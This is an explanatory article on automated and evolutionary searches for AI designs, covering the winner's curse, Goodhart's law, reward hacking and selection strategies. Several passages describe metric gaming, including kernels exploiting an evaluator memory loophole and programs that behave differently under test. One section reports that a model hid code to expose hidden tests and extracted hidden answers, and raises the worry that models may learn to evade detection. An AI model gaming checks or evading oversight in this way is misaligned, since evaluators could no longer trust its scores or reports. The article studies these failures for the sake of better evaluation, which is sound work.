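The winner's curse can also arise when people, rather than an algorithm, pick the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It reports that the site let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 models this way in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

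If all 27 variants had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors above their average. The variants presumably did differ, so choosing the top scorer also selected for some real quality. A rival that submitted a single model got neither benefit. Singh and colleagues want every submitted score published permanently and suggest a limit of three private variants at a time. Most of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

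The researchers also found that companies with more models on the site have an advantage unrelated to luck, because they collect more of its users' questions and can train on them. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. New votes would correct a lucky score but not this advantage, because they would come from the same kind of users.

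### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to test the finalists again with new questions and new training runs, and to report only the new scores. For ASI-ARCH, retraining the best 20 small models five times each would have taken about 560 GPU-hours, or 6% of what it used for exploration. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the search never used for selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

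Making the search itself choose better is much harder. Hu and Tang tried choosing a winner on half of the questions and adopting it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, the final versions scored 1.6 points lower, give or take 1.2, than those produced by simply keeping any version that scored better. A conventional significance test was so strict that using it lost 7 to 12 points of the available improvement at sorting questions by type.

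Larger tests helped on some tasks. Raising the selection set from 16 to 256 questions increased the smaller model's real gain on the same sorting task from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference on school mathematics. The larger set also took 16 times as much computation per candidate. GEPA, a program that evolves instructions, did about as well with 16 questions as with 256, because the small test let it try about ten times as many candidates. But its own scores were badly wrong. On the sorting task, it reported a gain of 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2.

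Ageing removes lucky candidates without any extra tests. The search that produced AmoebaNet always discarded its oldest member, however well it had scored. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues argued that a design can therefore survive only through descendants, each of which has to train from scratch and score well, so a line that starts with one lucky run soon dies out. ASI-ARCH, by contrast, drew its parents from the ten highest scorers so far, where a lucky design can stay until enough others overtake it. Ageing also removes excellent designs from the population, so the engineer has to keep a record of them and retest the best at the end.

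A hidden evaluation selects candidates using a score they cannot access. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. The agent works on machine-learning and programming tasks and receives a public score for each attempt. AIDE² then grades the agent's final solutions on private data and keeps a rewrite only if the private grade, averaged over several runs, is the best so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

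Over this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score. A search guided by that score would have adopted them. The private grade is noisy too, so some may have been real improvements that scored poorly on the private data by chance. The search also used the private grade to choose among dozens of rewrites, so the final 0.778 is probably somewhat inflated. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the result on four benchmarks that the search had not used. Higher is better in every row, and the margins are one standard error.

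| Benchmark | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Weco's human-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

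The evolved agent is better than the one it started from on all four, so the search made real progress. Its lead over the human-made agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs, and the other two leads are within the noise. Separating a real lead from luck requires a second set of data for every task and enough runs to average out the randomness. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent was also better at running the search, but three searches per agent were too few to tell, and they judged a conclusive test too expensive.

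An engineer needs a random-search baseline to tell whether selection helped, because none of these measures shows that. The baseline scores the same number of candidates from the same space but doesn't use the scores to choose parents. Random search also reports the best of many noisy scores, so it benefits from luck to a similar degree, and any further advantage of evolution must come from selection. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar reported in 2019 that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading architecture search method that used weight sharing. Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues found around the same time that several leading methods did no better on average than picking architectures at random. For agents, the equivalent baseline is to spend the same compute on more attempts at each task, and Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit in which evolved agent programs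 did not consistently beat it.

The systems being compared must also have the same number of scored candidates. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-ARCH and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolution program, 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH's best design averaged 35.0% on the eight benchmarks, and OpenEvolve's averaged 34.05%. But ASI-ARCH produced about 45 working designs and OpenEvolve about ten. If all the designs had been equally good, the best of 45 would still have beaten the best of ten by about half a point by chance, roughly half the reported difference.

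## How can a search raise its score without producing a better design?

A lucky score usually falls when engineers repeat the test. But a candidate can score well every time and still be no better at what the engineers want, because its score comes from something other than the target ability. This is called metric exploitation or reward hacking, and more searching often makes it worse.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this collapse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

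### Four ways for a metric to fail

In the regressional case, the metric equals the target ability plus something unrelated:

F = T + noise

Selecting for a high F selects for both terms, including the noise. If the noise is luck, the result is the winner's curse. The noise can also be a lasting feature of the candidate, such as the fast early learning that short training runs reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest of the four mechanisms to counter, because an engineer who knows how large the noise tends to be can discount the scores.

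Extremal failure is harder to anticipate. The metric follows the target ability over the ordinary range, and the link breaks at extreme values. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of such surprises. In one, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored each by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Some produced tall towers that scored well without moving at all. The table uses invented figures, in centimetres, for an experiment of this kind:

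| Creature | Centre of gravity at rest | Jump | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| F | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| G | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| H | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Among the compact creatures, A to E, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by jump, so the rank correlation is 1. Among the towers, F to H, the order is exactly reversed, and the search picks H. A larger check of the metric might not have revealed the problem. If it had included 100 compact creatures in perfect order, all better jumpers than the three towers, the rank correlation over all 103 would still be 0.88.

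Krcah then changed the metric to the height above the ground of the block that had started lowest. Scores rose nearly tenfold, but the new winners still could not jump. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked the pole's foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Causal failure happens when the search raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Software tests have a similar weakness. Human code usually passes a test because the programmer understood the task, and people write tests with such programmers in mind.

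GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers ran it on a broken sorting program, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked whether the output was in order and an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate.

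Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the adversarial mechanism for agents whose goals conflict with the evaluator's. Selection can produce much the same pattern in digital organisms, which have no goals. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. After Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population.

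### Why a longer search can pick a worse winner

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from over-optimising a metric depends on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is very large. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

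Suppose a score measures quality exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a loophole that adds 10 standard deviations to its score, whatever its real quality. A search through 100 candidates has a 10% chance of including at least one loophole, and its winner is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. With 1,773 candidates, the number that ASI-ARCH scored, that chance rises to 83%, and the winner is on average only 1.0 standard deviation better. The larger search therefore runs nearly 18 times as many evaluations and, on average, produces a worse design.

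### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system at the company Sakana AI that evolves CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. Faster kernels reduce the time and energy that a model needs. Language models rewrite the code, and the system favours versions that run faster while giving the same output as PyTorch, a standard software library. The paper reported success on 186 of 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and gains of 50 times or more on a few operations.

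*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a Hackster news report, states that outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. With help from a Twitter user, Sakana traced the problem to a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several similar tricks. In one, the kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from reused memory, where the right answer may still be stored. In another, the program contains a real kernel but calls the standard library instead.

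The company revised its claims. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a new run on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all tasks and 1.49 times without the contaminated ones. Some fake speed-ups reached 50 to 120 times. One fake speed-up of 100 times adds about 0.5 to the average of 200 tasks, so three or four of them could account for the whole difference. The median reported in February was less sensitive to a few extreme values than an average is, but it came from an evaluator with a known loophole.

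The revised paper's new benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions so that a kernel can't pass by fitting one case. But the search tuned speed on a single input size. On sizes not used in the search, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while kernels for a more complex operation kept theirs.

Bad kernels can also cause problems after the search that produced them has ended. Sakana published an archive of about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) explains that other researchers who later compared their own results with the archive had to review the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem and move on to the next whenever they found gaming.

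Other projects have had the same problem as Sakana. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, found that reward hacking was common and added strict rule-based checks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a score also rose without the intended improvement.

### Language models that see the next word

The best-known exploit in architecture search is information leakage. During training, a language model predicts every token of a passage in parallel with the whole passage in memory, so the architecture has to stop each position from receiving information about later ones. If a candidate has a faulty operation, such as one that averages over the entire passage, the network can read the token it is supposed to predict, and its loss can fall very low. The same network is useless for writing new text, because the next token does not exist yet.

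Before training, ASI-ARCH used automated code analysis and a language model to check each design for errors of this kind. It then discarded any candidate whose training loss fell more than 10% below that of the baseline, DeltaNet. This rule catches large leaks, but a small leak can look like an improvement. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues give DeltaNet a loss of 4.39 and ASI-ARCH's best candidate a loss of 4.10, or 6.4% less. A design no better than DeltaNet would score about the same as that candidate if it leaked one token in 16 and predicted those tokens perfectly.

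The threshold could also discard a breakthrough. A loss 10% below 4.39 means the model typically gives the right token about 55% more probability. Few genuine improvements are that large, so the rule probably rejected few good designs, if any. But a search for radically better architectures is meant to find improvements of that size, and this rule rejects them without further checks.

Xu and colleagues also tested for leaks directly. The program runs a passage through the network, changes some of the later tokens and runs it again. If the network's internal states at earlier positions change, information is flowing back from the later tokens. This test doesn't depend on how good the loss is, so it can catch a small leak without rejecting a real breakthrough. It can still miss a leak that appears only at certain positions or passage lengths, which is a reason to vary both.

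ASI-ARCH applied the test only when it enlarged designs to 340 million parameters, so a slightly leaky design could have served as a parent throughout the exploration stage. Two passes through a small network take almost no time compared with training it, so the system could have tested every candidate. It could also have tested suspiciously good designs this way instead of discarding them.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

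After finding an exploit, an engineer still has to decide how to score it. The nonprofit METR (2026) faced this question in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In some attempts, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent program.

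| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it under METR's usual rule and probably above it under either of the other two rules.

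In an evolutionary search, the rule for scoring cheating would decide which candidate reproduces. Suppose an honest agent solves eight of ten easy tasks and three of ten hard ones, for 55% overall. A rival also solves eight of the easy tasks but cheats on all the hard ones. The rival scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if the engineer discards those attempts and 90% if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts favors the rival because it removes the hard tasks from the rival's average but leaves them in the honest agent's.

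Counting cheating as failure is the best of the three rules, but it penalises only the cheating that the evaluator detects. Suppose 1% of a population cheats undetected, and each cheat leaves three times as many children as a non-cheat. After five generations, cheats will make up about 70% of the population. METR similarly worries that a sharp drop in future models' visible misbehaviour may mean they have learned to evade detection. It also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. A search over agent programs rewrites those prompts, so it could increase cheating without changing the underlying model.

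Models that actively manipulate a metric are a recent problem. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to do this, but predicted that stronger ones might.

### What the defences miss

Using several measures helps if a trick that raises one leaves the others unchanged. If a useless candidate has a one-in-ten chance of scoring well on each of three measures, and the chances are independent, it scores well on all three only once in 1,000 times. If all three measures rely on the same target files, deleting those files falsely raises all three scores. A weighted average gives weaker protection than a minimum standard on each measure, because a huge gain on one can make up for losses on the others.

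ASI-ARCH's combination of loss and benchmark scores would have given little protection against leakage. Benchmarks should expose a leaky model, because one with advance access to the words of each multiple-choice option tends to give every option a high probability, which makes the right answer hard to separate from the wrong ones. But the small models without leakage also scored close to chance, so a leaky one would hardly have scored lower.

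Checks outside the search can reveal when a score no longer reflects the goal. AIDE², which selects research agents by private grades, relies on this idea. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses it to measure the problem, by evaluating the agents' code on a held-out set of real tasks. However, a check that runs the same evaluation code will share its bugs. A check also stops being independent of the search once its results determine which candidates survive. Ofria's test environment was separate from the main population, but programs still evolved to pass it.

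Language models can do some of the checking. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned three of them to spot kernels that would not compile, misuse memory or give wrong numbers. Their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%, on sets of only 30 kernels where guessing would score about 50%. This screening raised the share of valid kernels in one set of tasks from 55–70% to 80–85%. That saves a good deal of testing time, but a checker that errs on about a quarter of kernels would still let many wrong ones through in a search that produces thousands.

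Human review works best on results that look absurd. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the winner had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, which removed that loophole but didn't show how many others remained. The next winner broke a different law of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

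Reviewers can also miss exploits. Sakana's team had checked its best kernels for obvious exploits and for accuracy over a range of inputs, but missed a flaw that an outsider later helped to find. A small leak that improves the loss by 5% may go unnoticed. A review at the end of the search also comes too late to save legitimate designs that the search discarded in favor of exploits.

An engineer can catch some loopholes before the search starts by scoring candidates that are known to be worthless, such as a program that returns an empty list, a kernel that does nothing or a tower that stands still. These take minutes to build, and if any of them scores well, the metric is faulty. This check wouldn't have caught the programs that stopped copying under test, because nobody had thought of that behavior.

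## Should a search always keep the highest scorers?

Even a metric that measures every candidate correctly can lead a search away from the best design. If the route to that design passes through worse ones, a search that breeds only from its top scorers will discard the worse designs before they can lead to it. An engineer should keep a record of the top scorers, but often has good reason to breed from others as well.

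### Peaks and valleys

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape, and designers of evolutionary searches still use his picture. Each possible design is a point, designs that differ by one change are neighbours, and the height of a point is its fitness score. A local peak is a design that scores higher than all its neighbours, and the global peak is the design with the highest score of all. A search that accepts only improvements climbs until it reaches a local peak and stops there.

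Suppose a coding agent can acquire two new habits, with these invented results:

| Design | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60% |
| Writes its own test first | 57% |
| Retries up to three times | 55% |
| Does both | 72% |

Writing a test takes time, and an agent that never retries gains nothing from learning that its solution failed. An agent that retries without a test can't tell when it has succeeded, so it sometimes replaces a correct solution with a wrong one. An agent that does both retries only when its test fails. The scores are accurate, but the metric is deceptive because each change lowers the score on its own, even though the two together give the best design. A search that keeps a child only if it beats its parent will reject each change and stay at 60%.

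Now suppose the search has 100 possible changes to choose from. If each child receives two at random, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so the search needs about 4,950 children on average to find the right one. If each child receives one change and the search keeps weaker designs, it needs about 50 children to find one of the two halfway agents. If it then picks that agent as a parent one time in ten, it needs about 1,000 more to find the second change. This is much faster than trying random pairs, but if the search picks the halfway agent less than about one time in 49, random pairs are faster.

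The landscape also depends on how the search makes changes. A language model that can infer why tests and retries belong together may add both in one edit, which makes the 72% agent a neighbour of the starting agent and removes the valley between them. Many older searches instead relax the rule of always keeping the highest scorers. One method breeds from the best of three randomly drawn candidates, which sometimes selects a weaker design, and simulated annealing accepts some harmful changes.

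### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, thought such repairs did not fix the underlying problem. A metric that rewards closeness to the goal may not reward the steps that lead there. They compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones.

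The engineer first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. The program then compares each new candidate with the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, and finds the k whose behaviour was most similar. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. If k is 3 and a robot's nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, its novelty is 2. A robot with neighbours at 40, 50 and 60 has a novelty of 50 and is much likelier to become a parent, even if it finished further from the goal. Candidates above a set threshold of novelty join the archive permanently, which discourages the search from going back over old ground. The program also checks whether each candidate has solved the task, but only to know when to stop.

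Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. NEAT, a program that starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections, evolved the networks under three selection rules. The first rewarded novelty, measured by the robot's final position, the second rewarded a final position near the goal, and the third gave every robot a random score. Runs could last up to 250,000 evaluations.

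| Maze | Runs per rule | Solved with novelty | Solved with distance to goal | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

Selecting for novelty and selecting for closeness to the goal both solved the medium maze in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the distance-based search about 56,000. On the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can get there. The distance-based search did no better on this maze than a search using random scores, while novelty search succeeded in all but one run.

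The researchers got a similar result with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for selection by distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from selection by distance covered 6.8. Selection by distance can favour a robot that falls forward a long way, which is a poor starting point for learning to walk. Novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall over, and then the robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

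Lehman and Stanley drew a broad conclusion from these experiments: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score guides the search. The reasoning is plausible. We can guess the intermediate steps to a robot that crosses a room, but nobody knows the intermediate steps to a generally intelligent machine, so nobody can write a metric that rewards them.

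The mazes are weaker evidence for this than the success counts suggest, because straight-line distance is an obviously bad metric for a maze. An engineer with a map could measure distance along the corridors, and that score would rise steadily as the robot approached the goal. Lehman and Stanley would answer that ambitious problems don't come with a map. That is fair, but it means the experiment illustrates their claim about ambitious goals without testing it. They also warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better.

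### Novelty needs a measurement too

Novelty search replaces one metric with another, because someone must still decide which differences in behaviour count. Comparing robots by their final positions already relies on knowing that solving a maze means reaching a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal and rewarded unusual distances, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite corners can be equally far from the goal, so the program treated useful new positions as old ones.

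Novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly when the researchers used a more detailed description of behaviour, recording each robot's position 200 times along its route (400 numbers per robot). It also worked with a very coarse description, which divided the maze into a four-by-four grid, but took about 117,000 evaluations, roughly three times the usual number. The method failed when they removed two outer walls, because robots could then wander into endless empty space, where each new stopping point was novel but did not help solve the maze. The number of possible behaviours seems to matter less than the number that are both easy to reach and useless.

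A search for novelty could go on collecting new mistakes almost forever, which is a serious problem for AI design. Suppose an image classifier sorts 1,000 test images into ten classes, and its behaviour is its list of answers. There is one way to get every image right, 9,000 ways to get exactly one wrong, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists in all. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that classification may not suit the method, because neither physics nor walls limit what a classifier can do.

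Novelty search also needs a test of success to identify a solution, and it doesn't reward refining one after finding it. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find approximate solutions and an ordinary metric to improve them, or rewarding novelty and performance on that metric at the same time.

Sinha and Chen (2022), in *Novelty Driven Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, tried rewarding both. Their search scores image classifiers with shared weights and selects for accuracy and novelty together, using a Pareto front. They define the similarity of two architectures as

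similarity = shared operations / (operations in the first + operations in the second − shared operations)

If two designs have six operations each and share two, their similarity is 2 / (6 + 6 − 2) = 0.2 and their distance is 0.8. The search found a classifier with 97.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about a third of a GPU-day. EvNAS, an earlier evolutionary method that also used shared weights, reached between 96.93% and 97.39% in four runs. The new design beat the best of these by seven images in a test set of 10,000, which is weak evidence that novelty helped. This kind of novelty also concerns wiring, and two differently wired networks may behave almost identically.

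### One champion per niche

Quality-diversity search keeps many different kinds of design and selects for quality within each kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a few features of a design, such as its size and speed, and divides each into ranges to make a grid of cells.
2. The program generates some random designs, measures the features and score of each, and puts it in the matching cell. If two designs fall in the same cell, the higher scorer stays.
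3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the design there.
4. It measures the copy. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy takes it. If another design is there, the program keeps whichever scores higher.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Only designs in the same cell compete, so a low scorer survives if it is the best in its cell. With the coding agents above, the engineer could use a grid of four cells, based on whether an agent writes tests and whether it retries. The agent that writes tests scores 57%, less than its parent, but it enters an empty cell and stays there. The program will sooner or later pick it as a parent, add retrying and reach 72%.

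That works because the grid separates the two habits that matter. If the engineer had used code length and running cost instead, the 57% agent might have landed in its parent's cell and lost. MAP-Elites therefore has the same weakness as novelty search, since both depend on a description chosen before anyone knows what will matter. Adding features makes it more likely that the right one is included, but the grid grows quickly. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. A search with ASI-ARCH's 1,773 candidates would fill less than 0.2% of the million-cell grid, so few designs would compete.

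### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the grid by treating the number of children as a sign of how thoroughly the search has explored a design. The program keeps every agent that can still edit code. It selects parents roughly in proportion to their scores and in inverse proportion to their number of working children. As a simple illustration, let an agent's weight be

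weight = score / (1 + children)

An agent that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.30, so it is three times as likely to become the next parent. That advantage disappears as the program creates children from the weaker agent. No agent's chance falls to zero. The rule needs no description of behaviour, but it can treat a near-copy of a well-explored agent as unexplored, because the copy starts with no children.

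Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and compared it with three altered versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
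| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Always editing the highest scorer achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so greedy selection is a decent rule here, though the archive improves on it. The run without an archive made almost no progress, but it didn't follow that rule. It replaced each agent with the next working one, even when the next one was worse, so a single bad edit could harm every later agent.

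On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 of 50 tasks and the greedy version solved 15. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the greedy version's scores vary as little, its 30.0% is too low to be bad luck, but the researchers give only one figure for it. The winner's curse probably also inflates the headline gain. On the complete Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, and the starting agent solved 14.2%.

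Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A strictly greedy search would not have bred from either. These drops could be valleys like the one in the worked example, or they could be bad luck, since a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. An archive helps in both cases because it keeps low-scoring agents available as parents.

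### Judging a design by its descendants

An agent's score measures how well it solves tasks now, but its value as a parent depends on the agents descended from it. The 2025 paper *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. For example, an agent might solve many tasks through interdependent special rules that later edits tend to break, while a simpler agent that solves fewer tasks is easier to improve.

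The paper's remedy is clade metaproductivity, a score pooled over an agent and all its descendants. (A clade is a biologist's term for an ancestor and everything descended from it.) Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out how the program estimates it. It applies the rule that Darzi and colleagues tested, with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f), to the whole clade's successes and failures. The results here are invented:

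| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own tasks solved | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Solved by its three children | 18 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Clade total | 30 of 80 | 49 of 80 |
| Estimate | 31/82 = 38% | 50/82 = 61% |

Agent A's own score is higher, but the program is much more likely to choose B as a parent. Until an agent has children, its clade contains only itself, so the estimate comes entirely from its own score. The new measure therefore takes time to become useful, and the program has to edit an agent to find out whether it was worth editing.

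At each step, the program either tests an existing agent on one more task or creates a new agent. It creates one only if

N^α ≥ number of agents

where N is the number of task evaluations so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the program can have about 10 agents after 100 evaluations and about 100 after 10,000, so the average number of tests per agent rises from 10 to 100. When it chooses an agent to test, it uses that agent's own record. When it chooses a parent, it uses the clade's.

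The Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using fewer CPU-hours. Its designers also evolved an agent with the small model GPT-5-mini. When they ran that agent with GPT-5 on a different set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite, it matched the best officially checked agents designed by people. They call this human-level performance, but the comparison is with human-designed agents, not human programmers.

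The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite will help. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, access to the true clade metaproductivity would be enough to simulate such a machine. A real search can only estimate this value from the descendants it has produced, so the theorem supports the choice of target but doesn't show how close the search gets to it.

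### Tests of the same idea in 2026

Coding is a favourable case for using scores to choose parents, because an agent that writes code well can probably also edit its own. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that this link fails elsewhere. A better poet is not necessarily better at modifying its own program. Their system separates the part of an agent that solves tasks from the part that makes edits, and lets the agent rewrite both. It keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its rule for choosing parents. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes, evolves a reviewer alongside the agent.)

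Versions of the system without the archive's open-ended exploration made little or no progress. Agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were also good at creating agents for grading mathematics, and nearly all of the benefit came from the editing part. Skill at producing good descendants evidently transfers between fields, and a task score measures it only indirectly. However, the main experiments choose parents by task score, so they don't test whether selecting directly for editing skill would work better.

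The Mendel Gödel Machine gives another reason to keep lower-scoring designs. It uses the Huxley rule to choose parents but changes how they make edits. When two lines of agents have tried the same task and one has failed, the failing agent can study the other's attempt and adapt what worked. An agent with a low total score may still solve a task that the leader cannot, so it is useful even if it never becomes a parent. With a fixed Qwen model, the search raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

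Liu and colleagues also support their method with a mathematical model, but that model can't show whether an archive helps a search to cross valleys. It represents an agent as L switches, of which d are set wrongly, and each task requires k particular switches to be right. The chance of solving a task is

((L − d) / L)^k

An agent with 20 switches, 10 of them set wrong, solves 12.5% of tasks if each task needs three correct switches. Correcting one switch raises this to 16.6%, and each further correction raises it again. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and a greedy search would not get stuck below it.

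EvoTreeNAD, the search that builds image classifiers without a seed design, provides a closer comparison of selection rules. Yu and colleagues also value a design by its descendants, and they considered three ways to combine the family's scores: the maximum, the mean, and the mean of the top fraction. These invented families have ten designs each, and the top fraction is 30%:

| Family | Maximum | Mean | Mean of the top 30% |
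|---|---|---|---|
| A: one design at 0.9, nine at 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| B: ten designs at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: four designs at 0.9, six at 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The maximum gives A and C the same score, although A succeeded once and C succeeds four times in ten. A family's maximum also never falls, however many weak designs the search adds to it. Yu and colleagues prove that choosing by the maximum is equivalent to a greedy search that makes several children, continues from the best and never returns to the others. The mean ranks B highest, although B has never produced an excellent design, because C's failures lower its average. The mean of the top 30% ranks C highest, and a family can keep a high value only by continuing to produce good designs.

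In a controlled test on CIFAR-10, this rule beat both the greedy search and selection by the family mean. The result also raises a question about the Huxley rule, which partly resembles the mean. It pools every success and failure in a clade, but that program tests its better agents more often, so their results carry more weight in the total.

EvoTreeNAD goes back to the top scorers once the search is over. It follows the most valuable line of descent through the finished family tree, takes the three designs on that line with the highest rewards, and trains them in full.

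## Is there a formula for general intelligence that a search could maximise?

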